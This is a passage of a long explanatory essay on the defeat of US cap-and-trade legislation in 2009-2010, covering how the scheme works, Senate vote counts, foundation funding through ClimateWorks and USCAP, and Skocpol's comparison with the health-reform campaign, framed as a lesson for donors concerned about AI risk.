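# Climate foundations, the 2010 defeat of cap-and-trade, and what it implies for AI-risk donors

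## The cap-and-trade bill and its defeat, 2003 to 2010

Between 2007 and 2010, a coalition of large companies and environmental organisations, with heavy backing from foundations, tried to get the US Congress to set a legal limit on the country's carbon emissions. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in June 2009. The Senate never voted on its own version, which Democratic leader Harry Reid abandoned in July 2010.

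Campaigners, funders and scholars still dispute why the bill failed. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argued that the campaign had spent its money on insider bargaining and advertising, and had neglected organised support across the country. Her argument is now also relevant to donors who worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, because they too fund campaigns aimed at legislators. They have to choose between a narrow coalition of groups that share that worry and a broad one that includes groups with other main goals, such as unions or churches.

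### How cap-and-trade works

Under cap-and-trade, a government decides how many tons of a pollutant a group of firms may emit in a year and issues one permit, or allowance, for each ton. At the end of the year, every firm must hand in an allowance for each ton it emitted. A firm that runs short can buy allowances from a firm with some to spare. For carbon, reformers wanted the government to issue fewer and fewer allowances over the following decades, so that emissions would have to fall.

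If two power plants each emit 200 tons under a combined cap of 300, together they must cut 100 tons. The first plant can cut its emissions for $10 a ton, and the second, which has older equipment, for $50 a ton. If a regulator orders each plant to cut 50 tons, the first spends $500 and the second $2,500, for a total of $3,000. If the first plant makes all the cuts, the total for the same 100 tons is $1,000.

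Trading reaches the cheaper result even if the regulator knows nothing about either plant's costs. Suppose each plant gets 150 allowances. The second plant would pay up to $50 for an extra allowance, and the first would sell one for anything over $10. They might settle on $30. The first plant then cuts 100 tons for $1,000, sells its 50 spare allowances for $1,500 and ends up $500 ahead. The second pays $1,500 for those allowances instead of spending $2,500 to cut 50 tons itself.

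The government could auction all 300 allowances instead of giving them away. At the same price of $30 each, it would raise $9,000. The first plant would still do all the cutting, because cutting would still be cheaper for it than buying allowances, and total emissions would be the same. But the Treasury would get the $9,000 that the plants would otherwise have received in the form of free allowances.

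Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) note in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that in cap-and-trade schemes generally, the same firms end up holding the allowances whoever receives them first, unless trading is unusually costly. Legislators can therefore use free allowances to win over an industry or a region without loosening the cap. They can also auction the allowances and use the revenue to cut taxes or subsidise clean energy. If they pay most of the revenue to residents in equal shares, the scheme is called cap-and-dividend.

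Actual bills mixed these methods. Senator Norm Coleman, a Republican co-sponsor of a 2008 Senate bill, explained in the Congressional Record (2008) how it would divide allowances in the first year. Over 38% would have gone free to power plants, manufacturers, energy consumers, coal-dependent states and others. Another 36% would have gone to states and emitters to encourage them to use clean energy and store carbon. The government would have auctioned only 25% and spent the proceeds on energy technology and worker training.

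### The acid-rain precedent

Reformers trusted cap-and-trade because it had already worked once. In 1990 Congress applied it to sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, proposed the scheme and signed it into law. The House passed its version by 401 to 21 and the Senate by 89 to 11. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* lists 39 of the 45 Republican senators in favour.

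From 2000 the law capped total emissions from about 3,200 generating units at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Owners faced a fine of $2,000 for each ton above their allowances, and instruments measured emissions continuously, so nearly everyone complied. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power-plant emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004 while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. In the research they surveyed, estimates of the savings compared with rules that dictate equipment or emission rates range from 15% to 90%. The programme also cost substantially less than analysts had forecast.

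Some of that was luck, because Congress had deregulated railway freight rates a decade or more earlier, and low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana became much cheaper to ship to power plants in the Midwest and East. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, about a third of the early reductions would have happened for that reason alone. The programme was a real success, but it tackled an easier problem than a carbon cap would, since it covered almost nothing except power plants and a carbon cap would reach into most of the economy.

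Cap-and-trade's political appeal was at least as strong as its economic case. Economists who wanted to use markets had developed it, and some large corporations and Republicans liked it. According to Skocpol, climate reformers took the 1990 law as their model and meant to repeat both its methods and its bipartisan vote. Both major presidential candidates in 2008, Barack Obama and John McCain, endorsed versions of cap-and-trade.

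### Sixty votes in the Senate

A bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it. The House can pass a bill by simple majority. The Senate has no general time limit on debate, so a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end, which is called a filibuster. Supporters can force an end to debate through a motion called cloture, under Senate Rule XXII. Cloture requires the votes of three-fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 when the chamber is full, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the motion.

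The first Senate votes on a carbon cap failed without a filibuster. McCain and Joseph Lieberman, then a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a cap as an amendment on 30 October 2003 and lost 43 to 55. The amendment needed only a simple majority, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00420*. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) counts six Republicans for it and ten Democrats against. McCain was undaunted. "You can only win by marshaling public opinion," he said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003).

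In June 2005 the two senators tried again and lost by a wider margin, 38 to 60. The vote was again on an amendment that needed only a simple majority. Six Republicans again supported it, but 11 Democrats now opposed it. Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005) attributed some of the Democratic opposition to the new version's subsidies for nuclear power.

In June 2008 the filibuster stopped a bill from Lieberman and the Virginia Republican John Warner. Senators had voted 74 to 14 to take the bill up, but that vote committed them to little. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 141* records 32 Republicans among the 74. On 6 June, when supporters moved to close debate on the main text, they got 48 votes to 36, with 16 senators absent. Seven of the 48 were Republicans. The 48 were a majority of those present but 12 short of the 60 needed, and the Democrats withdrew the bill.

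Six of the absent senators had said on the record that they would have voted yes. *Global Warming*, from the League of Conservation Voters, a group that scores legislators on environmental votes, therefore counts 54 supporters. The motion would still have failed if all 54 had been present. The count is a reasonable figure for peak support before 2009, though a senator who votes to close debate has not promised to vote for the bill.

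### The House bill of 2009

In November 2008, Obama won the presidency and the Democrats enlarged their majorities in Congress. On 15 January 2009, days before the inauguration, the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) published a detailed blueprint for a national cap-and-trade system. USCAP was a coalition of environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and companies, including Duke Energy, General Electric and Shell. It had launched in 2007, and its members had since bargained over terms they could all accept. Obama's first budget message listed climate and energy legislation among his main reforms, alongside health care and education.

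Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman of California and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, sponsored the bill that followed, the American Clean Energy and Security Act. It would have cut greenhouse-gas emissions by 17% from their 2005 level by 2020 and by 83% by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. It would also have required a fifth of the country's electricity to come from renewable sources by 2020, though energy savings could count for part of that. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the bill would cost the average household $80 to $111 a year, according to EESI (2009), an energy and environment institute. Opponents called it "cap-and-tax".

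The House passed Waxman-Markey by 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009, the first time either chamber of Congress had passed an economy-wide cap on greenhouse gases. The Clerk of the House lists the vote under that date as roll call 477; Skocpol mistakenly gives 29 June. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats against it. If four of those Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed.

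### The Senate, from summer 2009 to July 2010

The backlash started almost at once. Members of Congress held their usual public meetings at home during that August's recess. Few people attend these meetings in most years, but this time protesters from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that had formed to oppose Obama's economic stimulus, came to shout at Democrats over both health reform and Waxman-Markey. Well-funded advertising campaigns targeted the senators who would have to decide on a climate bill in the autumn. Supporters of the cap hurriedly set up a "war room" and their own publicity campaign.

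In the Senate, the Democrats Barbara Boxer and John Kerry struggled to move a bill like the House's, and it did not reach the floor in 2009. That October, Kerry and Lindsey Graham, a conservative Republican from South Carolina, announced in the *New York Times* that they would write a bipartisan bill. Lieberman, by now an independent, soon joined them. The three senators offered conservatives easier permits for nuclear plants, money for cleaner coal technology and more domestic oil and gas drilling. They then spent months negotiating with Republicans, hesitant Democrats and industry groups. The fullest account of these talks among the works used here is *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Dineen 2011), an MIT master's thesis that draws heavily on Ryan Lizza's reporting for the *New Yorker*.

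Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed a rival cap-and-dividend bill. Energy producers would bid for all their permits at monthly auctions, and 75% of the revenue would go back to consumers. Dineen counts competition from this bill among the things that complicated the three senators' work.

On Christmas Eve 2009 the Senate passed health reform with exactly 60 votes, from 58 Democrats and two independents. In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican, won a special election for the Massachusetts seat that the Democrat Edward Kennedy had held until his death, which cut that bloc to 59. The loss mattered somewhat less for the climate bill than it seems, because its sponsors had always needed Republican votes to make up for the Democrats from coal and oil states whom everyone involved expected to vote no.

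By spring 2010 Kerry, Graham and Lieberman had a bill, and Graham was nervous. He had warned his partners that delay would make him a target on Fox News, and on 15 April the Fox website ran a headline that linked him to higher petrol taxes. On 24 April, two days before the planned unveiling, he pulled out. In a letter to Kerry and Lieberman he blamed Reid's decision to put immigration reform ahead of their bill, calling the decision "a cynical political ploy".

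The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico four days earlier. The resulting spill might have helped a bill against fossil fuels, but this one expanded offshore drilling to attract conservatives. Kerry and Lieberman published it in May without Graham, as the American Power Act, with almost the same targets as Waxman-Markey. In an Oval Office address on the spill, Obama praised the House bill but did not mention Kerry and Lieberman's. In early July, an alliance of large environmental groups wrote to him, begging him to take charge personally.

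By that point at least five Democrats looked likely to vote no, and no Republican had committed to vote yes. With 59 senators in the Democratic bloc, that left the sponsors at least six votes short of 60, with no obvious source for them. Reid dropped the effort in July 2010, before the August recess. In November the Democrats lost their House majority, which ended any prospect of passing Waxman-Markey again.

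### Theda Skocpol's question

Skocpol is a professor of government and sociology at Harvard. In 2013 she also directed the Scholars Strategy Network, which connects progressive-minded academics with public debates, and she had recently co-written a book on the Tea Party based on interviews with its local activists. The Rockefeller Family Fund asked her to write her report on the climate campaign, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*. The fund was hardly neutral. Its director, Lee Wasserman, sat on the panel that discussed the report at Harvard in February 2013, where he complained that environmentalists said too little to the general public.

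Skocpol used her own interviews, the work of other scholars and two journalists who had spoken to most of the participants, and Eric Pooley's book *The Climate War*. Pooley, a reporter, wrote the book from inside the campaign and finished it before the campaign's final collapse. He admired USCAP's leaders and later took a senior job at the Environmental Defense Fund, but Skocpol valued the book because it recorded what those leaders expected before they knew they would lose.

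She granted that the defeat was unsurprising in one respect, because the bill needed 60 votes and Democrats were divided by region over coal and oil. But the same Congress, in the same recession and under the same president, had passed an equally sprawling health-reform law in March 2010. She asked why the health campaign had succeeded when the climate campaign had not, and what the climate reformers and the foundations behind them would have to build before they tried again.

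## How foundations planned and paid for the campaign, 2004 to 2010

Foundations were paying for work on a carbon cap well before the United States had a president likely to sign one. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, built on the Hewlett-Packard fortune, supported the National Commission on Energy Policy, a bipartisan panel of experts that recommended a national cap-and-trade system in 2004. Skocpol credits Hal Harvey, then at Hewlett, with leading that support. John Holdren, later Obama's science adviser, took part in the commission.

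Harvey was involved in almost every later stage. He had founded the Energy Foundation, which passes money from other foundations to groups that work on energy policy. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that objects to this style of giving, he went from there to Hewlett and then, in 2008, became head of ClimateWorks, the fund in which the largest donors pooled their climate money.

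### The plan of 2007

In 2006 several foundations hired the consulting firm California Environmental Associates to work out where grants would do most to slow climate change. The sponsors were Hewlett, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation, the Joyce Foundation, the Oak Foundation and the Energy Foundation. The firm's report, *Design to Win* (2007), became the common plan of the biggest climate funders.

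The consultants first calculated that to keep warming below 2 degrees Celsius, the world would have to emit 30 gigatons (billion tons) less greenhouse gas in 2030 than it was on course to emit, a cut of about half. They consulted more than 150 specialists, listed the possible ways to cut emissions, and estimated how many gigatons each could save and at what cost.

The consultants then used three criteria to shorten the list. They favoured grants that would stop people building things that pollute for decades, such as coal plants and badly designed office blocks. They looked at the cost of each ton avoided. They also kept to places where large emissions cuts were possible, namely the United States, the European Union, China, India, and the tropical forests of the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia. The remaining options could cut emissions by about 11 gigatons a year by 2030. Tropical forests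 accounted for 2 of those, efficient new buildings and appliances for 1.7, and alternatives to coal power for 1.5.

The consultants told foundations to put sound carbon regulation first, but in their table they attributed all 11 gigatons to power, industry, buildings, transport and forests, and none to carbon regulation. The case for a carbon price was that it would reach every firm at once and redirect private investment on a scale no foundation could match.

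The plan left many mid-priced efficiency measures off the list of things to fund, because firms would adopt them once emissions cost money. The rest of the plan therefore depended on a carbon price. If Congress passed no law, the omitted measures would have neither a carbon price nor foundation money to support them. The consultants did not expect a price to be enough, since more than 30% of the necessary cuts would cost more than the likely price of carbon. For those cuts, they wanted building codes, vehicle standards and changes in how governments regulate utilities.

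The consultants were confident that the United States would put a price on carbon. They wrote that the open questions there and in Europe were when and how to do it, and no longer whether to, although the Senate had already rejected a cap twice. They were much more cautious about China and India, and advised against pressing them to adopt caps because that would be politically difficult.

The plan recommended four tactics for winning an American law. Foundations should help develop model policies and pay for analysis of bills. They should also educate voters, the media and legislators about the trade-offs, and "forge diverse stakeholders into broad coalitions". Matthew Nisbet (2011), in *Clear Vision for the Next Decade of Public Debate*, complained that the plan lacked any meaningful discussion of the social, political or cultural side of the problem. That is a little harsh, given the last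 two tactics, but each takes up only a single line, and the plan does not specify who would organise which voters, or where.

The consultants interviewed officials at 28 foundations and found that philanthropy was giving about $210 million a year to climate work of every kind, of which $176.6 million matched their priorities. They asked for roughly $600 million a year more, which would have nearly quadrupled total giving. Later accounts tend to be imprecise about these sums. Skocpol, for example, gives about $200 million for the priorities alone, which is closer to the total for all climate work.

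Their itemised budget came to between $525 million and $660 million a year. They set aside about a ninth of this, $60 million to $70 million, for getting carbon laws and treaties adopted worldwide. They thought a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, offered more leverage than an American law. The campaign for a US cap began as one item in this plan, and was far from the largest by budget.

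### ClimateWorks and the case for pooling

Hewlett's president, Paul Brest, looked for partners. In Reuters' *Hewlett Foundation plans climate change grants*, he said American donors had many initiatives but nothing "going where the carbon is". He hoped for a joint fund that would eventually give away $500 million to $600 million a year.

In 2008 Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation of Minnesota launched ClimateWorks in San Francisco. Hewlett committed $500 million, its largest grant ever. The Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions* puts the three foundations' total at more than $1.1 billion. Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley, journalists whose interviews Skocpol used, say the commitments covered five years. That is about $220 million a year, a little over a third of what the consultants had asked for.

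Some of that money never went to ClimateWorks. McKnight's share was $100 million, according to Insurance Journal (2009), but its $20 million a year was for both ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Designed to Win Climate Policy Fights* estimates that Packard gave ClimateWorks between $40 million and $60 million a year. At that rate, Packard would have given at most $300 million over five years, leaving the three foundations about $200 million short of their total. Either the pledge ran for longer or it included grants made outside the fund.

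ClimateWorks was a regranting foundation, meaning it took in other foundations' money and decided who should receive it. Its *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020) describes the original plan as pooling money and distributing it through a formal network of partners to the countries and industries with the highest emissions. Many of those partners were regional foundations with their own grantees.

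The Energy Foundation did the same kind of work, with money from Hewlett, McKnight and others. By Nisbet's ranking, the Sea Change Foundation, also in California, was the country's fourth-largest environmental funder in 2009. Both invested in cap-and-trade alongside ClimateWorks and its founders.

The designers had serious arguments for pooling funds. If a few countries and industries produce most of the emissions, donors who each follow their own interests will probably miss the largest opportunities. The consultants described philanthropists as swamped by contradictory advice, and a shared ranking was meant to resolve the contradictions. "Everything is ranked by magnitude, location, and sector," Harvey told the *New York Times*. Hewlett also had few programme officers, according to notes on the foundation by Open Philanthropy (2013), another grantmaker, so it was easier to let specialist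 bodies choose the grantees. In its report for 2011, ClimateWorks added that a central hub could carry lessons quickly from one country to another.

The foundations also had past successes. The consultants credited about $6 million of grants in China with preventing nearly a gigaton of emissions, through efficiency standards for factories, appliances and cars. Their estimates were rough. They gave two figures for the car standards, 314 and 97 tons avoided per dollar, though even the lower one would be a bargain. But the grants for the car standards had worked by giving technical advice to officials who could then write a rule, whereas a cap on emissions across the American economy needed votes from senators whose states mined coal.

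Pooling also left very few people in charge of strategy. Harvey and a Hewlett colleague sat on the steering committee for the 2007 plan, and Harvey then ran the fund that carried it out. Eric Heitz of the Energy Foundation sat on the same committee, and his foundation later received and regranted money under the plan. The plan's scientific advisers included staff from the Natural Resources Defense Council and the World Resources Institute, both members of USCAP.

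Once ClimateWorks was running, it paid the management consultants McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly to develop the strategy further, according to *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). The consultants divided the work into a grid of six regions and five sectors, which became known as the "Sudoku", and estimated the possible savings in each square.

If the plan was wrong about American politics, most of the large grants would have shared the mistake, and a group with a different theory would have had trouble finding another funder of that size. A case study of ClimateWorks' first years, later commissioned by Hewlett and Packard, found that the organisation took in too little feedback and that its narrow approach made no allowance for changing attitudes or outside events.

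It is harder to show that the foundations talked environmental groups into cap-and-trade. Nisbet thinks funders "strongly shaped—if not defined" the movement's agenda. But he also describes the Environmental Defense Fund as the policy's chief promoter, and it had rich donors of its own. The hedge-fund investor Julian Robertson gave it more than $40 million between 2005 and 2009, a period in which it spent $144 million on climate change. The evidence fits just as well with foundations paying groups to do more of what they already wanted.

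### How much went to the American bill

Most of ClimateWorks' aims lay in other countries or in other kinds of policy, so the $1.1 billion was not the budget of the cap-and-trade campaign. Scientific American's *Charities Warm to Climate* gives the example of a grant to a materials scientist in Beijing who was trying to cut emissions from cement.

Nisbet made the best available estimate of how much foundations spent on cap-and-trade. He collected the public records of nine foundations that had sponsored the 2007 plan or said they followed it, including ClimateWorks, the Energy Foundation and Sea Change. For 2008 to 2010 he found 1,248 climate and energy grants, worth about $368 million, and sorted them by purpose. About $39 million supported cap-and-trade. Another $32 million supported work on an international agreement or on particular countries' policies, $18.7 million paid for campaigns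 against coal plants, and more than $48 million paid for policy and economic analysis.

Scientific American reports that Hewlett alone gave $549 million to climate work in 2008, so Nisbet's total of $368 million must exclude Hewlett's $500 million grant to ClimateWorks. Excluding it is correct because the total already includes ClimateWorks' own grants, and adding Hewlett's grant would count the same dollars twice.

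On these figures, cap-and-trade received a little over a tenth of the money. The $39 million is best treated as a minimum, because some foundations had not yet published all their records. Nisbet estimated that the nine had actually given more than $560 million. A general grant to a group whose staff spent 2009 on the bill could also easily be recorded under another heading. Twenty-five organisations received $182 million, almost half of the total, and 14 of them were leaders in the push for cap-and-trade.

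The Bipartisan Policy Center in Washington received the most, $34.6 million. By comparison, foundations tied to the Koch brothers, billionaire industrialists who paid for much of the opposition to carbon limits, gave $31.3 million to all conservative organisations between 2005 and 2009. Nisbet used this comparison to argue that climate funders were at least as strategic as the Kochs and had far more money.

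### Inside USCAP

By 2009 USCAP had six environmental members and 26 corporate ones. The environmental members were the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the World Resources Institute, the Nature Conservancy, the National Wildlife Federation and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change. The companies included PepsiCo, the oil companies Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips, the carmakers Ford and Chrysler, electricity producers such as Duke Energy and Exelon, and manufacturers such as General Electric, Dow and Alcoa.

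Tax law gave the environmental groups a strong reason to want corporate partners. Most of the groups were charities that could take tax-deductible gifts. In return, the law usually limited each to spending $1 million a year on direct lobbying and $250,000 on rallying the public behind particular legislation, limits that did not apply to companies. A coalition that split the oil, gas and electricity industries might also avoid a repeat of 1993, when, as Bartosiewicz and Miley point out, those industries defeated an energy tax.

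The members of the US Climate Action Partnership first agreed on principles. In "A Call for Action", they asked Congress for mandatory limits on emissions, with trading of emission allowances. According to the Pembina Institute's *The US Climate Action Partnership*, this was the first time that large American companies and environmental groups had united at this scale behind common recommendations.

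The details took much longer to negotiate. Each member paid $100,000 a year, and its chief executive had to take part in the talks, which were run by the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in mediation. If all 32 members paid in full, the dues came to about $3.2 million a year, so USCAP itself cost very little. Expert staff cost more, and foundation grants to the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council helped pay for them.

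The members had to settle how far and how fast emissions should fall, and how many allowances each industry should get. The companies disagreed about allowances with one another as well as with the environmental groups.

They also bargained over offsets. An offset is a credit for an emission cut made outside the cap, for example by a landowner who leaves a forest standing. A firm can buy offsets and use them in place of allowances. Unlike free allowances, offsets let the capped firms emit more in total, which raises overall emissions unless the outside cuts are real.

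Nisbet credits USCAP with a lead role in shaping and promoting the House and Senate bills that followed its January 2009 blueprint. The agreement behind the blueprint constrained environmental groups more than companies. A company could sign the blueprint and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against the bill, while an environmental group could not campaign for tougher terms without breaking up the coalition. In Skocpol's account, the groups therefore made steady concessions through 2009 and 2010, especially on free allowances and offsets.

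### The public campaign

While USCAP worked on the terms of the legislation, other organisations tried to win over the public. The largest was former vice-president Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection. Gore thought that environmental groups were all using climate change in their own fundraising appeals and garbling the message. He wanted a single campaign of mass persuasion, like those of the oil industry, and in 2008 he announced that the Alliance would spend $300 million over three years to recruit 10 million advocates.

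Skocpol puts the Alliance's budget at $80 million to $100 million a year, close to what Gore announced, but the Alliance spent much less. Nisbet found that it spent $115 million in total over 2008 and 2009, including $34 million on advertising in 2009. Gore's announcement may also have helped the other side. An advertising coalition for the coal industry used the $100 million a year that Gore was expected to spend to persuade its members to give more. The coalition spent $31 million on advertising in 2009, nearly as much as the Alliance.

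Clean Energy Works concentrated on the bill itself. Paul Tewes, who had directed field organising for Obama in 2008, led it, and Obama's pollster Joel Benenson also worked for it. Skocpol reports that it deployed about 200 organisers in 28 states in the Midwest, West and South, and spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate's deliberations. She dates its launch to the summer of 2009, just after the House vote, while Nisbet places its founding early that year. Either way, organisers had at most a few months in their states before senators went home to face the August protests.

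Nisbet's description makes Clean Energy Works sound more like a movement than Skocpol's does. He counts 50 partner organisations, including labour, religious, national-security and minority-rights groups. So the climate campaign had a broad coalition of sorts, and it paid for 200 organisers in 28 states. But that is only about seven per state, and Skocpol says most of the money in both public campaigns went on advertisements.

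The advertisements promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" but avoided the contents of the bill, so they did little to help most people understand it. In a Rasmussen poll of May 2009, shortly before the House vote, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. The Environmental Defense Fund was still looking for better wording in 2010, when it joined News Corporation in sponsoring research by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz. Skocpol came to think that the campaign's basic mistake was having insiders work out the law while advertisers sought general goodwill for it.

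### Which side had more money?

After the defeat, many environmental leaders blamed their opponents' wealth, especially that of the Koch brothers and the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby. Nisbet, a communication scholar at American University, examined this explanation in the study already cited, better known as *Climate Shift*. The Nathan Cummings Foundation paid for the study with a $100,000 grant.

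He compared the national environmental groups with the conservative think tanks, advocacy groups and industry associations that opposed them. He took each organisation's 2009 income and programme spending from tax returns, annual reports and other sources, and estimated how much of that spending went to climate and energy. He also added up the lobbying spending of the two wider coalitions, including their corporate members.

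| 2009 | Environmental side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.7 billion | $907 million |
| Spending on all programmes | $1.4 billion | $787 million |
| Estimated spending on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million |
| Share of spending free of legal limits on lobbying | 19% | about two-thirds |
| Lobbying on all issues, wider coalitions | $229 million | $272 million |

Nisbet concluded that environmentalists had narrowed the financial gap with their opponents, and that the push for cap-and-trade "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history".

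Joseph Romm, who wrote the blog *Climate Progress*, and Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University, disputed his claim that the two sides had comparable resources. Brulle had himself criticised the big environmental groups for years, arguing that they should have been mobilising people instead of promoting limited policies to the public.

Nisbet's own figures give the critics a good deal of support. If 19% of the environmental groups' $394 million was free of limits, they had about $75 million to spend directly on lobbying or on rallying voters behind a bill. By the same measure, the opponents had about $173 million, two-thirds of their $259 million. The opponents therefore had more than twice as much of the money most useful in a fight over legislation.

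The lobbying totals are weaker evidence than they look, because they include everything each supporter or opponent of the bill spent on lobbying that year, whatever the subject. All of General Electric's lobbying counts as support, for example, and all of Exxon Mobil's as opposition. Nisbet warned against reading the totals as money spent on cap-and-trade, and offered them only as a measure of the power each coalition could have used. Even that measure overstates the supporters' power, because USCAP's companies could also be paying members of associations that opposed the bill.

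So the claim of parity is doubtful, but environmental leaders still cannot blame their defeat on a simple shortage of money. Supporters of the cap had hundreds of millions of dollars, skilled consultants and some of the world's largest companies on their side. Which side had more money may not have mattered much. Nisbet cites research on nearly 100 policy issues by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that the poorer coalition was no more likely to lose. An unnamed official in the Obama administration complained that the environmental groups had "spent like $100 million" and had not converted a single Republican.

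## Skocpol's comparison with the health-reform campaign

Skocpol thought Nisbet had overstated the environmentalists' resources, but she agreed that probably no earlier environmental bill had had so much money behind it. She was more interested in how the campaign had used the money, so she compared the cap-and-trade campaign with the one for health reform, which had succeeded in the same Congress.

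### Two market-based reforms in one Congress

Besides being similar in size, the two reforms both worked through markets, left existing companies in business and had some Republican origins. Some health reformers still wanted single-payer insurance, in which the government taxes everyone and pays for everyone's care, as Canada's does, but the most influential experts of the 2000s had set that aside. Their plan kept private insurers but regulated them, gave people subsidies to buy cover on new regulated markets called exchanges, required everyone to have insurance, and extended Medicaid, the federal programme for the very poor. Massachusetts had adopted a version in 2006 under a Republican governor, Mitt Romney, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had promoted the requirement to buy insurance.

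Because the two campaigns had so much in common, Skocpol discounted two explanations that she kept hearing from environmentalists in Washington. They blamed the recession, and they blamed Obama, who they thought should have put the climate bill ahead of health reform or at least fought harder for it in the Senate. She pointed out that these explanations contradict each other. If the recession had ruled out a cap, nobody should have tried to pass one in 2009, but those who blamed Obama were assuming that success had been close.

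The recession did not stop the House from passing Waxman-Markey or Congress from passing health reform, but it may still have hurt the climate bill more. Fear of losing a job gives people a new reason to want affordable insurance, as health reformers told them at the time, but it also gives them one to resist higher electricity bills.

Skocpol had a better answer on Obama. The people she interviewed from both campaigns, including health reformers who had won, made the same complaint about him in almost the same words. The White House kept him out of the bargaining over each bill until a majority was close, then sent him to collect the last votes. He did this for Waxman-Markey months before he did it for health reform. In the Senate, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, asked the climate bill's supporters to "get me some Republicans", but the bill never got close enough to passing for Obama to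 try.

Past experience led the two groups of reformers to prepare differently. Climate reformers hoped to repeat the success of the 1990 acid-rain law, while health reformers wanted to avoid another failure like that of 1993 and 1994, when President Bill Clinton's plan collapsed in a Congress that his own party controlled. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, had classed parts of Clinton's plan as taxes, and this scared off conservative Democrats. When Peter Orszag later ran the office, he made sure it worked out its methods for health bills in advance. Clinton's allies had also lacked organised support in the states and districts, and some foundations wanted to build it this time.

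Skocpol does not call either group foolish. Before 2009, she writes, neither approach looked irrational.

### Health Care for America Now

Health Care for America Now (HCAN) was the largest attempt to organise support for reform outside Washington. According to Cramer and Novick's *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign*, its founders included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions; two large unions, AFSCME for public employees and SEIU for service workers; and the online campaign group MoveOn. HCAN counts 1,000 participating groups in all 50 states, representing 30 million people. Presumably most of them had joined a union or a community group for other reasons and had never signed up to a health campaign.

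The campaign's main funder, Atlantic Philanthropies, had no health programme, but its new president, Gara LaMarche, thought a Democratic victory in 2008 would create a historic opportunity. In the summer of 2007 Atlantic gave small planning grants to two organisations, and in the spring of 2008 it chose between their proposals.

One proposal came from FamiliesUSA, an established advocacy group for health-care consumers. The group wanted to work in 15 battleground states to tell people about the general advantages of reform, and to assemble broad coalitions of interested parties. It did not plan to have its partners negotiate what a reform should contain.

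HCAN's plan was bolder and covered all 50 states. In each, HCAN would contract with a lead organisation and hold it responsible for events and for pressing legislators. HCAN had already listed the local unions and community groups that could take part, so it could call on their existing members instead of recruiting its own. It also meant to work in the districts of nearly all Democrats in Congress, including those in safe seats, because it expected nominal supporters to need pressure too.

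Every HCAN member had to sign up to a detailed common programme. Policy disagreements had undercut earlier centre-left alliances, and the organisers wanted to settle any such disagreements before the campaign began. Each organisation on the steering committee also had to lend two staff members and contribute at least $500,000 in resources, $100,000 of it in cash, though HCAN could ask smaller minority-led groups for less cash. USCAP also charged members $100,000 a year, so joining either coalition was a serious commitment.

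Atlantic chose to fund HCAN. Soskis's *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act* lists the sources of the slightly more than $47 million that HCAN had raised by the time the law passed. Atlantic gave $26.5 million, which Skocpol rounds up to $27 million, and the California Endowment gave $4 million. Two smaller foundations gave $1 million each; one was the Oak Foundation, a sponsor of the 2007 climate plan. Individuals gave $6 million, of which $5 million came from the investor George Soros, and the member organisations paid about $9 million.

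Atlantic also paid in advance, whereas many foundations release a grant in stages and evaluate the results before each new payment. HCAN therefore knew its budget early and could plan for a long campaign, and its partners could trust it to survive until the vote.

HCAN spent less than half of what Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection spent in 2008 and 2009. That comparison somewhat understates the health campaign's spending, because HCAN was only part of the campaign. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, had been paying for research on reform since the 1990s. Soskis adds that the foundation put nearly as much as Atlantic's grant into a separate programme, Consumer Voices for Coverage.

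HCAN rallied its supporters around the public option, a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, had proposed it. Many activists wanted single-payer insurance but had no hope of getting it, while the leading Democrats wanted to keep private insurers. The public option gave the activists something to fight for within the Democrats' plan. *What Progressives Did Right to Win Healthcare*, an account from HCAN's side published in The Nation, argues that the organisers could never have built the coalition without it. HCAN also told its supporters to blame the private insurers.

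Skocpol calls this position "the left edge of the possible". It was far enough left to attract people who distrusted insider bargains, but HCAN could still support whatever bill the insiders produced.

That mattered after Scott Brown's election in January 2010, when many Democrats wanted to retreat. The House had included the public option in its bill, but Max Baucus, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, had never accepted it. In the final weeks HCAN dropped its demand for a public option and kept campaigning. Its local groups pressed House Democrats, especially newly elected ones, to vote for the compromise. Skocpol believes that without pressure from outside Washington, Congress would "surely have scurried away".

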